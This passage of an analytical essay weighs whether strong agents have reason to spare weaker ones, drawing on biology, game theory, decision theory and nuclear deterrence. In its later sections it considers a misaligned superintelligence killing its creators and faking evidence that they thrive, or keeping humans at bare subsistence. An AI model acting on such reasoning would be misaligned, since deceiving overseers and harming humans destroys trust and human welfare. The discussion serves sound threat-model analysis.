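Here b is the number of extra siblings the helper raises, c is the number of offspring it gives up, and r is its genetic relatedness to each. The cells of a young embryo are genetically identical, so r is 1 on both sides. A cell loses nothing by leaving reproduction to another cell if the body produces at least as many descendants as a result.

Members of insect families are less closely related. If a queen mates with one male for life, a worker's average relatedness (r) to her siblings is 0.5, the same as to her own offspring. Helping then passes on more of her genes if she can raise more than one extra sibling for each offspring she gives up. If the queen mates equally with two males, average relatedness to siblings falls to 0.375, and the worker must raise more than 1.33 extra siblings for each offspring she gives up. *Multicellularity in animals* reports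 that insect colonies with permanently sterile workers evolved only where queens mated with a single male.

In some colonies that evolved later, queens have several mates and workers stop one another from laying eggs. Bourke considers this policing important for keeping such colonies together, but he and the biologist Jacobus Boomsma disagree about how much conflict mattered when the first colonies formed. Boomsma argues that lifelong pairing had already removed it. Bourke agrees that the first clonal groups of cells had no conflict to resolve, but thinks that insect families did, for example over which daughter might replace the founding queen. On either account, shared interests did much to hold colonies together before policing became elaborate, whereas an alliance of strangers would have to rely on policing from the beginning.

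Unrelated organisms have sometimes merged, however. The ancestors of mitochondria were not closely related to the cells that took them in, but mitochondria and their host cells now share a fate because neither can reproduce without the other. Most species also inherit mitochondria from only one parent, which limits competition between different lines of mitochondria inside a cell.

The most durable partnerships in evolution formed where the members lost the option of leaving, which makes evolution an awkward precedent for the view that keeping options open leads to cooperation. A liver cell has far fewer possible futures than a bacterium, and its reliability depends on that. The larger unit may gain options that its parts never had, but nothing makes it gentle towards outsiders. A pike, for example, eats other fish even though its own cells cooperate almost perfectly.

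### Apoptosis and cancer

Apoptosis is Ryo's model for the exception that allows destruction with long-run benefits. In apoptosis, a dying cell cuts up its own contents in an orderly way and other cells clear away the remains. The process removes the webbing between a human embryo's fingers. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, development produces 1,090 body cells, of which 131 die on schedule. Cells with badly damaged DNA often destroy themselves before they can pass the damage on.

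Barring mutations, a cell that dies by apoptosis has the same genes as the body's eggs or sperm, so the genes for this death spread whenever it helps the body reproduce. A conqueror who compares himself to a surgeon or a body shedding bad cells has no such link with his victims. Apoptosis supports Ryo's exception only when the one destroyed shares fully in the benefit, which is true in very few of the cases where people want to use it.

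Cancer begins when the cells' shared interest breaks down. A mutation gives one cell's descendants an advantage over their neighbours, and further mutations may stop them from self-destructing. About half of human cancers have mutations in p53, a gene that helps trigger the death of damaged cells. Natural selection inside the body favours the cells that divide fastest, even though they will usually die with the patient, because that future death doesn't affect which cells multiply now.

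A few cancers survive the death of their host. One that affects dogs spreads as living cells during mating and has outlived its original host by thousands of years. It depends less on the survival of any one body, much as an aggressor with somewhere else to live has less reason to spare the place it is destroying.

Even so, bodies cope well with potential defectors. A human body has more than 30 trillion cells, any of which might start a tumour, yet most people live for decades without a fatal one. With so many cells, we would expect far more fatal cancers if one faulty cell were enough, but a cell must usually get past several safeguards. Large animals have evolved extra ones. Elephants, for example, have about twenty copies of the p53 gene, though most are incomplete. These safeguards work partly because every cell carries the machinery to kill itself, which few independent agents would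 accept.

### From past selection to agents who plan

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge asked whether values such as kindness could survive in a world with many competing AI systems. He argued that these values arose from competition, because groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't, and groups last only if they can punish members who cheat.

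He listed several conditions. The agents must have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must be able to gain from dealing with one another, remember who cheated, communicate well and have some way to prevent deception. He also thought they must be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because working out the best choice every time would be too hard.

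The biological cases suggest two further conditions. The consequences of an act have to fall on the actor or its relatives, as they do in clonal bodies and on undisturbed agar. The victims also have to survive long enough for something to rescue them. Millidge argued that when one species becomes too successful, others evolve to counter it, and compared this to a coalition forming against a bully. In the shaken flasks, the resistant strain did overtake the killers, but the sensitive strain had already died out. A refuge can keep victims alive for long enough, as refuges did for prey in some predator-prey experiments.

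One reader of the talk said that no natural force systematically produces goodness, including competition or a lack of it. Another participant, defending the talk, agreed but said that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution. A third pointed out that humans in that history had cooperated with others of similar power, and that other animals had fared much worse. This last point applies to the pike as well as to people, and it matters most for anyone who hopes that stronger agents will spare weaker ones.

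An agent that plans can also depart from what selection produced in the past. A worker ant keeps helping because her ancestors' helping was advantageous on average, and she cannot notice if it no longer is. A planner can cooperate for years and then stop once its partner is no longer useful. Millidge imagined very capable AI systems endlessly calculating the best moment to defect, but allowed that the answer might always be "never". One reader thought that defecting in this way takes no special intelligence, since ordinary people drop a habit as soon as it stops being useful. The same reader thought that only an agent that values friendship for its own sake is a dependable friend.

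Foresight can also prevent destruction. A killer strain that understood the rock–paper–scissors cycle would have spared some sensitive cells to hold back the resistant strain, and a tumour that could plan might stop growing before it killed the patient. But the tumour might instead look for a new host before killing the patient, and the killer strain might eliminate the resistant strain before turning on the sensitive one. Billions of years of selection on organisms that could not plan provide little evidence about which course a planner would choose.

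## Does the chance of meeting someone stronger protect the weak?

An agent that plans ahead may drop a weaker partner once the partner stops being useful. Ryo's argument for super-coordination is meant to restrain even an agent like that. However strong the agent is today, it may one day meet something stronger, so Ryo concludes that it should treat weaker agents as it would then want to be treated.

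Members of the alliance don't need to know one another. Each works out the rule for itself, follows it, and can expect help from any other member it meets. Members also watch one another. Ryo sets no minimum strength for joining. If agents above some level of power formed a group that excluded everyone weaker, even stronger agents could form one that excluded them.

### The insurance argument as an inequality

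Treating the weak well works like an insurance premium. Sparing them pays if

c < p × Δ × V.

Here c is what you give up by sparing the weak, p is the chance of meeting a stronger agent, Δ is how much a good record raises the chance that the stronger agent will spare you, and V is what you would lose if it didn't.

Suppose a lord could seize a village's grain, which is worth 1 to him, while his own lands are worth 100. He thinks there is a 20% chance that an emperor will invade. If that happens, he has a 40% chance of keeping his lands if he has treated villages well, and a 10% chance if he hasn't. A good record is worth 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 to him, so he leaves the grain alone. If the village also had a silver mine worth 10 to him, he would take it. The chance of meeting someone stronger therefore protects the weak only when they have little that the strong want.

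A lord who gives more weight to the distant future has more reason to spare the grain. If the emperor could not arrive for fifty years, a lord who values each year at 99% of the one before would still value the record at about 3.6 and spare the grain. At 95% a year, he would value the record at less than 0.5 and take the grain.

Ryo argues that an agent that doesn't know its rank should expect to be about average. A lord who has been stronger than everyone he has met has evidence that he is above average. If he has met n others, all weaker, and strength is distributed at random, the chance that at least one of the next m will be stronger than him is m/(n + m + 1). After 28 such meetings, the chance that the next stranger is stronger is 1 in 30, the point at which sparing the grain stops being worthwhile. If he expects to meet 29 more strangers, the chance that at least one is stronger is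 one half. How many meetings an agent should expect depends partly on whether distance shields civilisations from one another.

Plunder can also make the lord harder to beat. If plunder raised his chance of keeping his lands against the emperor by more than 25 percentage points, he would do better to take the grain, despite losing the 30-point benefit of a good record.

### What repeated games allow

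Game theory proves that cooperation can be stable in repeated games, which is weaker than Ryo's claim that cooperation is proven to be optimal. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes six players in a circle who, in each of many rounds, can either give the next player $5 or keep $2 for themselves. If everyone copies what the player behind them last did, all six can go on giving, and nobody gains by stopping, but one player who fails to copy correctly breaks the chain. If everyone always keeps the $2, nobody gains by starting to give. Repetition alone doesn't determine which of these two stable patterns the players will settle into.

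According to the folk theorem in game theory, almost any outcome can last if players are patient enough and each gets more than the others could force it down to. A village that a lord can ruin at will is guaranteed almost nothing, so the theorem is consistent with the village getting almost nothing.

One of Ryo's readers made a similar point with a story about lions who persuade gazelles to hand over one member of the herd at a time, to spare both sides the chase. Ryo replied that the gazelles could refuse and insist on better terms. But if they refused, the lions would go back to hunting them.

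### Homo moralis

Ryo also claims that Kantian behaviour, meaning doing what would be best if everyone did it, beats all other strategies in the long run. The closest support is a theorem by Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, about which preferences survive when people meet in pairs and the types that do better become more common. Someone of the type they call *homo moralis*, who plays x against a partner who plays y, tries to maximise

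(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The function π gives the player's payoff. The first term is what the player actually gets, and the second is what the player would get if the partner did the same. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the player's degree of morality.

Alger and Weibull find that the stable degree of morality equals the assortativity of the matching. This is the chance that someone of the common type meets another of that type, minus the chance that a rare newcomer meets someone of the common type. If people meet at random, it is 0 and selfishness is the stable outcome. For interactions between siblings, it is 1/2. Fully Kantian behaviour is stable only at 1, when people always meet their own type.

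For example, if the helper loses 1 and the partner gains 3, *homo moralis* helps when 3κ is greater than 1. Siblings would help each other, but strangers who met at random would not. In a later paper, *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, Alger and Weibull (2015) extend the theory to larger groups and conclude that selfishness is unstable whenever there is any assortativity. But slight assortativity supports only slight morality. At an assortativity of 0.05, people would help only if the partner gained more than twenty times what the helper lost.

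The theorem covers unequal roles only if each person is equally likely to hold either one. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, a coin toss makes one person rich and the other poor, and the rich one may share. If they have 90 and 10, and well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, a fully moral rich person gives away 40, one with κ = 1/2 gives about 23, and a selfish one gives nothing. Sharing works as insurance here, much as it does in Ryo's argument, because either person might have been the poor one. The theorem doesn't cover a farmer and a cow, because the farmer never had an even chance of being the cow.

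Other researchers dispute the theorem itself. Newton (2014) argues in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity* that the main result fails if assortativity can evolve too. Evolution then rules out, among other things, wasteful behaviour, where some people could do better without anyone doing worse. This is a more hopeful conclusion for cooperation. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* presents a counterexample to the central result and a way to repair that result. Neither criticism supports the claim that Kantians always win.

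### Cooperation between agents who reason alike

Oesterheld's own argument, which builds on Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, doesn't require the parties to meet or to have a record of each other's behaviour. In one game, each of twenty people can either give each of the others $2 or take $5. If everyone gives, each gets $38, and if everyone takes, each gets $5. Whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by taking. But someone who expects the others to reason as she does may conclude that if she gives, they probably will too.

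How strong the link must be is easy to calculate for two players. Let r be the chance that the other player cooperates if you do, minus the chance that they cooperate if you don't. If you can keep u or give the other player b, you should give when

u < r × b.

If each player is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, r is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the gift must be worth at least 5/3 times what the giver gives up. This condition has the same form as the insurance inequality, with r in place of Δ.

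To model agents of unequal power, Oesterheld arranges the players on a ladder instead of in a circle. Each player can give $5 to those below or keep $2, and nobody can do anything for those above. Repeating the game doesn't encourage giving, because recipients can never repay the giver. But a player who doesn't know her position probably has someone above her who reasons as she does. If she gives, that player probably gave too, so she can expect about $5 instead of $2.

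Oesterheld applies this to a powerful civilisation whose advisers recommend destroying a primitive one for its resources. He thinks there are good reasons to ignore the advice if no civilisation knows which is the strongest and their decisions are sufficiently correlated.

Oesterheld thinks there is one safe way to limit this generosity: excluding agents who don't cooperate on this basis. It is safe because every agent who does knows that the exclusion won't affect it. But it leaves many of the weak unprotected, since gazelles don't reason about correlated decisions, and neither do many people. Oesterheld also thinks that superrationality has few implications for dealings between agents on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. He intends it mainly for agents in parts of a vast universe that can never interact.

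### Unravelling from the top

If the players on the ladder know their positions, No. 1 keeps the $2 because nobody is above her. No. 2 knows he can expect nothing from her, so he keeps his $2 as well. The same reasoning applies to No. 3 and everyone below, so the strongest player's lack of a motive to give up the money can remove everyone else's.

The main reply is that a player may not know her rank. If players' decisions always match, she should give as long as she thinks her chance of being at the top is below 60%. If decisions match only 80% of the time, the limit falls to about 33%. Ryo adds that no agent in a universe nearly 14 billion years old can be sure it is the strongest, and that an agent would first have to work out why humans see no aliens. But Ryo grants that some explanations, such as intelligent life being extremely rare, could justify ignoring the rule altogether.

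Players might instead commit to giving before they learn their positions. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it follows the policy it would have chosen before it knew its situation. An updateless No. 1 would give, but Oesterheld accepts that once an ordinary No. 1 knows her position, she wins by keeping the money. He also suggests that players far down the list might do better not to think about the chain at all.

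Civilisations might hide to keep everyone uncertain, since open displays of power would show the strongest that it had nothing to fear. Hiding would fit Oesterheld's argument but not Ryo's alliance, whose members have to watch one another and check how each has behaved.

### Norms among civilisations that may never meet

A related idea, acausal normalcy, replaces bargains between particular civilisations with norms that most civilisations would accept if they thought about it. The most likely norms are about respecting boundaries, such as getting people's consent before entering their home or planet.

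Civilisations can in principle reach such an agreement without simulating each other, as a piece of logic called Payor's lemma shows. Let x mean that everyone keeps the norm, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose everyone will keep the norm given a proof that provable compliance would lead to actual compliance. In symbols, □(□x → x) → x. Then:

1. A proof of x would also prove □x → x, because anything implies a true statement.
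2. By the supposition, that proof would make everyone keep the norm. So □x → x.
3. Step 2 is itself a proof of □x → x, so by the supposition x follows.

The reasoning ends after a few steps, but its conclusion depends on everyone starting with that conditional willingness, and the lemma doesn't show that the strongest have it. The idea's proponent doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey these norms automatically, and says the norms won't solve the problem of AI safety.

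In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers norms that very powerful beings may already support. These beings, the "cosmic host", might be advanced civilisations, superintelligent AIs, gods, or beings simulating our world, and he thinks such a host probably exists. He gives prudential and moral reasons to respect its norms. By analogy, a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment on a train may have a moral reason to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to close it.

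Most of Bostrom's argument is about deference to the strong, whereas Ryo's is about mercy to the weak. Bostrom does not settle how much say a weaker civilisation would have, and one arrangement he mentions gives more votes to the more powerful. The members of the cosmic host might also conflict with each other. He notes that some prudential reasons for compliance depend on uncertainty that humanity might lose as it learns more, which is the unravelling problem again. A reply, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, objects that the idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about the motives of AIs and aliens and about whether advanced minds come to think alike.

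Another proposal, called "preserve progenitors", applies the insurance argument to a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human goals. Such an AI might keep its creators alive to show restraint to any civilisation it later meets, or because killing them would permanently close off an option. Whether it would do so depends on how it makes decisions.

| How the AI chooses | Would it spare its creators? |
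|---|---|
| Causal decision theory: the action with the best effects | Only if it expects sparing them to bring about something it wants, such as avoiding retaliation |
| Evidential decision theory: the action that would be the best news | Possibly, but ruthlessness might also be good news if ruthless agents tend to survive |
| Functional or updateless decision theory: as if choosing for every agent that reasons the same way | It has the strongest reason to, if it would gain from similar agents showing restraint |

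The proposal's author doesn't claim that this outcome is likely, and describes it as a conditional and temporary reprieve at best.

### What the weak cost

A reader of Ryo's post objected that alliances take resources to form and maintain, and that some members may never contribute enough to make up for this. Ryo replied that supporting the weak should take few resources because they need so little. That may be true of one village, but the total loss grows with the number of villages, while the benefit may not. If the lord must spare every village to earn a good record worth 6, and loses 1 for each village he spares, he has no reason to spare any of them once there are more than six. Members must also use resources to monitor each other and punish offenders, and each would rather leave that to the rest.

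The weak may also become dangerous. Humans might build a second superintelligence, or side with the first one's rivals. If there is a 5% chance that the village will grow strong enough to take all the lord's lands, his expected loss from sparing it rises by another 5. Together with the grain, that cancels the whole value of his good record. He could reduce the danger by keeping the village small and unarmed, but then he would be sparing it while taking away most of its options.

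### What a good record is worth

A record helps a lord only if the emperor can learn something about his character from it. A lord who plans to betray everyone would also give up 1 unit of grain for a reputation worth 6, so the emperor learns little from the sacrifice. The insurance argument works best when sparing the weak requires little sacrifice, but a small sacrifice is poor evidence of good character. A lord who gave the village much more would be more convincing, but he would then be giving up more for his insurance.

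Faking the record may be even easier. An AI could kill its creators and invent evidence that they were thriving, or force the survivors to look happy. Observers who expect this may ignore even genuine evidence. Ryo hopes that investigators and cryptographic proofs could expose the fakes. The progenitor proposal has no strong answer, beyond pointing out that an honest AI would want to make it easy to check that it treats its creators well.

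Oesterheld's version avoids this problem, because an agent that fakes cooperation has reason to think that similar agents are faking it too. But this reasoning deters only agents who accept that their choices are evidence about other agents' choices.

Past conduct would matter less if advanced AIs inspected each other's minds directly, as some writers expect. But an AI might refuse to let a stranger inspect its mind, since the stranger could exploit what it found.

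The emperor might also prefer ruthless lords, perhaps because he wants allies who will do his fighting. Suppose some possible emperors would treat a merciful lord better by 0.3 and the rest would treat him worse by the same amount. Sparing the grain is then the better choice only if more than about 58% of the possible emperors favour mercy. Nobody has evidence about what unknown superior beings prefer. This lack of evidence matters most when the chance of meeting one is tiny, because a slight change in the guess about their preferences can then change which choice is better.

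Visible ruthlessness can benefit the ruthless person even when nobody admires it. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) gives an example in which pairs of people fish in a shared lake and can see each other's preferences. Two people who care only about their own catch each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. If one of them instead enjoys others' losses, that person fishes harder, and the partner sees this and cuts back. The spiteful person then earns slightly more than 16 and the partner about 15, so spite can spread among people who care only about their own catch, as long as they can see it.

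### Bare survival

Even a stronger agent that follows the rule may do very little for the weak. Suppose the lord gives up 1 by leaving the village free and earns a record worth 6, but gives up only 0.1 by keeping a few families alive in a stockade and earns a record worth 5.5. His net gain is 5 from the free village and 5.4 from the stockade, so he builds the stockade. A superintelligence might likewise keep some humans alive at bare subsistence, with no say in their future, which on some moral views would be worse than extinction.

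Ryo wants members to increase the options of as many agents as possible, which would rule out the stockade. But the lord has a selfish reason to meet that standard only if the emperor can tell a free village from a captive one and cares about the difference.

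## What makes a safe haven hold, and who pays for it?

A village that cannot rely on a lord's mercy has to make sure he would lose more than he gained by attacking it. Ryo's "safe islands of bloom" would have to do the same against anyone who wanted to destroy them, for as long as such people exist.

### What a breach must cost

Let K be the cost of an attack to the attacker, q its chance of success, G what success is worth to him, and L the punishment he expects afterwards. The haven holds as long as

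K + L > qG.

Suppose a village's treasury is worth 100 to the lord. A siege would cost him 40 and succeed 60% of the time, and nobody would punish him. He would gain 20 on average, so he attacks. If a better wall raises the cost of the siege to 50 and lowers his chance of success to 40%, he would lose 10 on average, so he doesn't attack.

Hardening a haven mainly raises K, and hiding it lowers q. Dispersal reduces the G that any single attack can win, and quick restoration reduces G for an attacker who only wants to destroy. The threat of retaliation raises L. If an attacker would spend everything he has to destroy the village, the village is safe only if he lacks the means to breach it.

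The condition must also hold after the attacker responds. If the village pays 30 for a tower and the lord can cancel its effect with 10 worth of ladders, the village loses unless it is more than three times as rich as the lord. *Thinking About America's Defense*, the memoir of General Glenn Kent, describes a study he led on limiting the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack. The study concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such defence with a larger attack, for less than the defence had cost. The United States then gave more priority to being able to strike back.

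### Hardening, concealment and dispersal

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Wohlstetter (1958) estimates how shelters would change the number of nuclear weapons needed to kill half of a city of 900,000 people. Without shelters, five half-megaton weapons landing an average of two miles off target might be enough. If the inhabitants had shelters that withstood 100 pounds per square inch, the attacker would need about 60 weapons, and with deep rock shelters the attacker might need more than a thousand.

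But attackers can improve their aim. When shots scatter over an area much larger than the target, halving the typical miss distance makes each shot about four times as likely to hit. Attackers can also use more weapons. Wohlstetter considered ten bombers at ten separate sites, each in a shelter that only a direct hit could destroy. He estimated that if the enemy could fire ten thousand missiles at them, a bomber's chance of surviving would be about one in a million.

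Concealment forces an attacker to search or to strike everywhere. In 1979 the American government planned to move 200 missiles secretly among 4,600 shelters, so that an enemy would have to hit every shelter to be sure of destroying all the missiles. The plan, which the government dropped in 1981, made sense only if an extra shelter cost less than an extra warhead. Concealment can also fail suddenly. If a spy had learned which shelters held missiles, the attacker would have needed to hit only those 200.

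Hiding also makes it harder for the defenders to act together. Wohlstetter thought submarines and other moving launchers would survive an attack well but might never receive the order to respond, because the enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the centres that sent them. Constant movement is expensive too. The public record showed that America's bombers averaged 31 flying hours a month, about 4% of the time, and that some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people in the 1950s nonetheless believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air and ready to fight.

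Dispersal is worthwhile only up to a point. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers cost about $500 million over five years, and that a missile costing about $16 million might destroy it on the ground. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better. At ten to one, the air force would have to divide the squadron among ten bases, and pay for the extra bases, just to make each target worth no more than the attack on it. More sites also put more people in control of weapons, which raises the risk of an accident.

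A haven can also last by repairing damage quickly rather than preventing it. *Beyond Defensive Technology* includes sprinklers, airbags and emergency stockpiles among the technologies that help people "bounce back". Restoration requires something intact to restore from, such as the archive Wikipedia's editors use. A town that keeps its spare seed in the same barn as the rest could lose all of it in one fire.

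### Striking back after a first strike

Wohlstetter's main point was that powerful weapons deter an attack only to the extent that they would survive it. One old bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy a great many modern bombers and missiles on the ground.

He listed six hurdles that such a force must clear. It has to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime. In war it has to survive the attack, receive the order to respond, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. If each bomber had an 80% chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, about 33 out of 100 would complete the mission. If only 10% survived the initial attack and the other chances stayed at 80%, about four would.

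Those four must also be able to do more damage than the attacker would accept. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War, so its leaders might accept great losses if they thought waiting was riskier. The immediate danger was smaller than he feared, since the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles in 1960. But his test for a deterrent remained sound, and the United States came to rely on submarines and buried missiles that could pass it.

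*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) argues that defence has typically worked through such threats, and seldom because it took fewer resources than attack. It suggests that physics may be the reason, because blowing up a region has always been easier than keeping it in order. This account of defence fits nuclear weapons well but is too sweeping as history, since trenches, vaccines and software patches protect people without threatening anyone.

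The threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if he can be identified, has something to lose, and believes the threat. Once a haven is destroyed, its survivors gain nothing by destroying the attacker's home, so he may doubt that they would do it. An alliance founded on preserving options would have the added difficulty of convincing its enemies that it was willing to destroy their options.

### A network of havens

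No single site has to last forever if the others can resettle it. In 1969 the ecologist Richard Levins published a model of insect pests that die out in one field and return from another. Let p be the share of sites with inhabitants, e the yearly rate at which inhabited sites fall, and c the rate at which each inhabited site would found new ones if all the others were empty. Settlers add to the total only when they reach an empty site, so the share changes at the rate

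dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep.

It stops changing when c(1 − p) equals e, which gives

p = 1 − e/c.

If c is 0.2 and e is 0.05, each site lasts 20 years on average and 75% of the sites have inhabitants at any time. If attacks double e to 0.1, the share falls to 50%, and at 0.15 it falls to 25%. Once e reaches 0.2, settlers cannot refill sites fast enough, and every site eventually empties. Below that point the network recovers well from disasters. With e at 0.05, a small remnant would grow by about 15% a year at first and double in less than five years.

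The model assumes that settlers can use a fallen site again. If attackers permanently ruin some sites, leaving a share h usable, the inhabited share settles at h − e/c. In the first example e/c is 0.25, so ruining three-quarters of the sites would eventually empty the whole network, even though the other quarter would still be usable. The decline near this threshold is slow, so the last inhabitants might not notice it for decades.

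The model also assumes that sites fall independently. Suppose ten inhabited sites each have a 5% chance of falling in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If instead the sites fall only to a single attack that destroys all ten, with a 5% chance each year, the average rate of loss is the same, but nobody is left to resettle them, and the network has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. Even a 0.5% yearly chance of such an attack gives a 39% chance of losing everything within a century.

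Spreading sites out doesn't necessarily make their risks independent. A fire or a band of raiders has to travel from one village to the next, which gives the others some warning. But Wohlstetter pointed out that missiles have predictable flight times, so an attacker could fire them in a sequence that struck Okinawa, Britain, California and Ohio almost simultaneously. Havens can also fail together because they run the same flawed software or depend on the same supplier of medicine. Making them independent means duplicating much of what they could have shared, and each loses some of the benefit of trading with the others.

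### Huffaker's mites

Huffaker (1958), in *Experimental studies on predation*, tested a similar idea with two species of mite, one that feeds on oranges and another that preys on it. NIMBioS's *Predator-Prey Dynamics* describes how he set out oranges and rubber balls on trays and covered part of each orange with wax to control how much food it offered. In simple layouts, the predators found and ate nearly all the prey, then starved.

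The two species survived together only when Huffaker made the habitat more complex. He laid petroleum jelly barriers that slowed the crawling predators and put up small posts from which the prey could drift away on silk threads. According to Macmillan's *Populations of consumers and consumed populations fluctuate in regular cycles*, a university textbook, the two populations then went through three cycles of growth and decline in eight months. The prey kept dying out on one orange and starting again on another before the predators got there.

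No orange was a lasting refuge, but the prey survived because they could reach empty oranges faster than the predators could follow. If the predator had been able to fly, this habitat might have ended like the simple ones. The experiment is therefore evidence for havens only where the inhabitants can move or rebuild faster than their attackers can find them.

Continuing the earlier work, Huffaker, Shea and Herman (1963) kept predator and prey alive together for 490 days on three shelves of oranges in a cabinet, until a disease broke out. But when they tripled the food and changed nothing else, the predators multiplied so much that they overexploited the prey after its first boom in every trial. A richer haven can likewise support more people who live by robbing it. Huffaker and colleagues also suggested that predators may synchronise the cycles in separate places. That would weaken the network,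 because settlers need some sites to be thriving while others fail.

Later theory shows that a refuge's effect depends on whether it protects a fixed share of the prey or a fixed number. Suppose one refuge protects 10% of the prey and another always has room for 100. In a population of 1,000, both protect 100. If the population crashes to 50, the first protects only five, while the second protects all 50. In the simplest equations for predators and prey, protecting a fixed number makes the swings in their populations settle down, but protecting a fixed share only has the effect of making the predators worse at catching prey, and the swings never die away. The ecologist James McNair showed in 1986 that some refuges can even create large, lasting swings in populations that would otherwise have become steady. A haven therefore needs a minimum size that is maintained even in bad years, and a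 budget set as a fixed percentage of income would shrink just when the danger was greatest.

### Producing and plundering

Defence uses resources that could have gone into production. Hirshleifer's "The Paradox of Power" (1991) models two sides that each split their resources between producing and fighting, then divide their combined output according to their fighting strength. In the model, the poorer side often catches up because it gives up less by fighting.

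Take the simplest case, where each side's share of the product equals its share of the total fighting effort. If the two sides have 200 units of resources between them, each does best to spend 50 on fighting, and each ends up with 50:

| Resources of the rich and poor sides | Spent on fighting | Produced | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 120 and 80 | 50 and 50 | 70 and 30 | 50 and 50 |
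| 150 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 100 and 0 | 50 and 50 |

In the last row, the poor side produces nothing and takes half of what the rich side makes. Half of all resources go into fighting in every row. These results are discouraging for a prosperous alliance with a poor and aggressive neighbour.

The paradox depends on how decisive fighting is. If each side's share of total income depends on the square of its fighting effort, a small lead in effort brings a large lead in income. With resources of 150 and 50, the rich side puts about 64 into fighting and ends with 53, while the poor side puts in all 50 and ends with only 32. So decisive weapons protect a rich haven from poor raiders, but they also let a rich aggressor conquer everyone else.

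Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim added a separate choice of fortifications in "Swords or Plowshares?" (1995). In a simplified version of their model, an owner with goods worth 100 first spends H on walls. A raider then spends F on attack and takes a share θF/(H + θF) of the goods, where θ is the strength of a unit of attack against a unit of wall. The raider's first unit of attack gains him 100θ/H. He therefore doesn't attack at all if H is at least 100θ, and the owner can work out the best amount to spend:

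| Strength of attack (θ) | Spent on walls | Share of goods kept | Left after paying for the walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100% | 90 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 100% | 60 |
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 25% | 12.5 |

When attack is weak, the owner keeps everything by building walls that are just strong enough. Complete safety takes more resources as attack grows stronger. Once θ passes one half, the owner does better to build lower walls and accept some plunder. Defenders may therefore give up on a perfect haven well before it becomes technically impossible.

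### Sharing the bill

When several havens share one defence, each would like the others to pay for it. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser's "An Economic Theory of Alliances" (1966) treats deterrence as a public good, meaning that it protects every member of the alliance, whether or not it has paid.

Suppose that spending S on a common wall saves the members of an alliance 20√S in total. Spending 100 would be best for the group, because beyond that each extra unit saves less than it costs. Suppose also that one member owns 80% of the property behind the wall and two others own 10% each. The large member counts only its own 80% of the savings, so it spends 64. Each small member would spend only 1 if it were alone, so it adds nothing to the 64 already spent.

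Olson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in NATO, where the larger members tended to spend a larger share of their national income on defence. The small members had a good bargain, but the alliance as a whole was likely to have too little defence.

An alliance of equals does much worse. If ten members each own a tenth of the property and each counts only its own savings, together they spend 1 when they should spend 100. This conflicts with Millidge's condition that agents have roughly equal power. Equality makes it easier to resist a bully, but leaves nobody with enough at stake to build the wall alone. A dominant member would build most of the wall, but would be harder to restrain.

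An alliance can escape this problem by making each member's payment depend on the others' payments. Suppose the ten equal members agree that each will pay 10 as long as all the others do. Each then gains 20 from the finished wall. If one member refused, the others would stop paying and there would be almost no wall, so everyone has a reason to pay. This works only if members can see what the others have paid and believe that the others would really stop. Defences that benefit only those who pay for them, such as a lock on a member's own door, don't have this problem.

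### The growth gap

Spending on defence does lasting harm if it slows growth. If a haven and its enemy start out the same size, and the haven grows by 4% a year while the enemy grows by 5%, then after a century the haven will be about 50 times its original size and the enemy about 131 times, which makes the enemy 2.6 times as large as the haven.

The haven may still be safe. If the enemy has to outspend it three to one to break in, a lead of 2.6 to 1 isn't enough. But the enemy's lead reaches three to one after about 115 years. If the defensive advantage were ten to one, the haven would last about 240 years. Stronger defences delay a faster-growing enemy, and each doubling of the defensive advantage adds about the same number of years, here 72.

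If cooperation raises the haven's growth by one percentage point, the gap disappears. If it raises growth by one and a half points, the haven is 1.6 times as large as its enemy after a century. Cooperation could have this effect through trade, shared inventions and fewer internal fights. The enemy may also have trouble sustaining 5% growth, because a power whose members plunder one another wastes resources, as the two sides in Hirshleifer's example do.

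A haven's growth also depends on what it cuts to pay for defence. If it spends a steady 20% of its income on walls, it can grow as fast as before by cutting feasts and palaces, but it may fall further behind every year if it cuts schools and workshops. This may be why Ryo accepted that the alliance should put growth and power first. But an alliance that spends nothing on the weak until it has won the race leaves them unprotected until then.

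### Can open societies stay ahead?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch gives a reason to expect cooperation to outpace destruction. He argues that societies which allow criticism find and correct their mistakes, and therefore create knowledge faster than enemies who suppress criticism. On this view, an open society protects itself best by continuing to invent, and would give up its main advantage if it tried to stop dangerous discoveries.

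Some good evidence supports the mechanism. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best physicists, and several of them later helped build the American atomic bomb. Trofim Lysenko set Soviet biology back by decades. Stalin supported his mistaken ideas about heredity, so critics could not safely challenge them.

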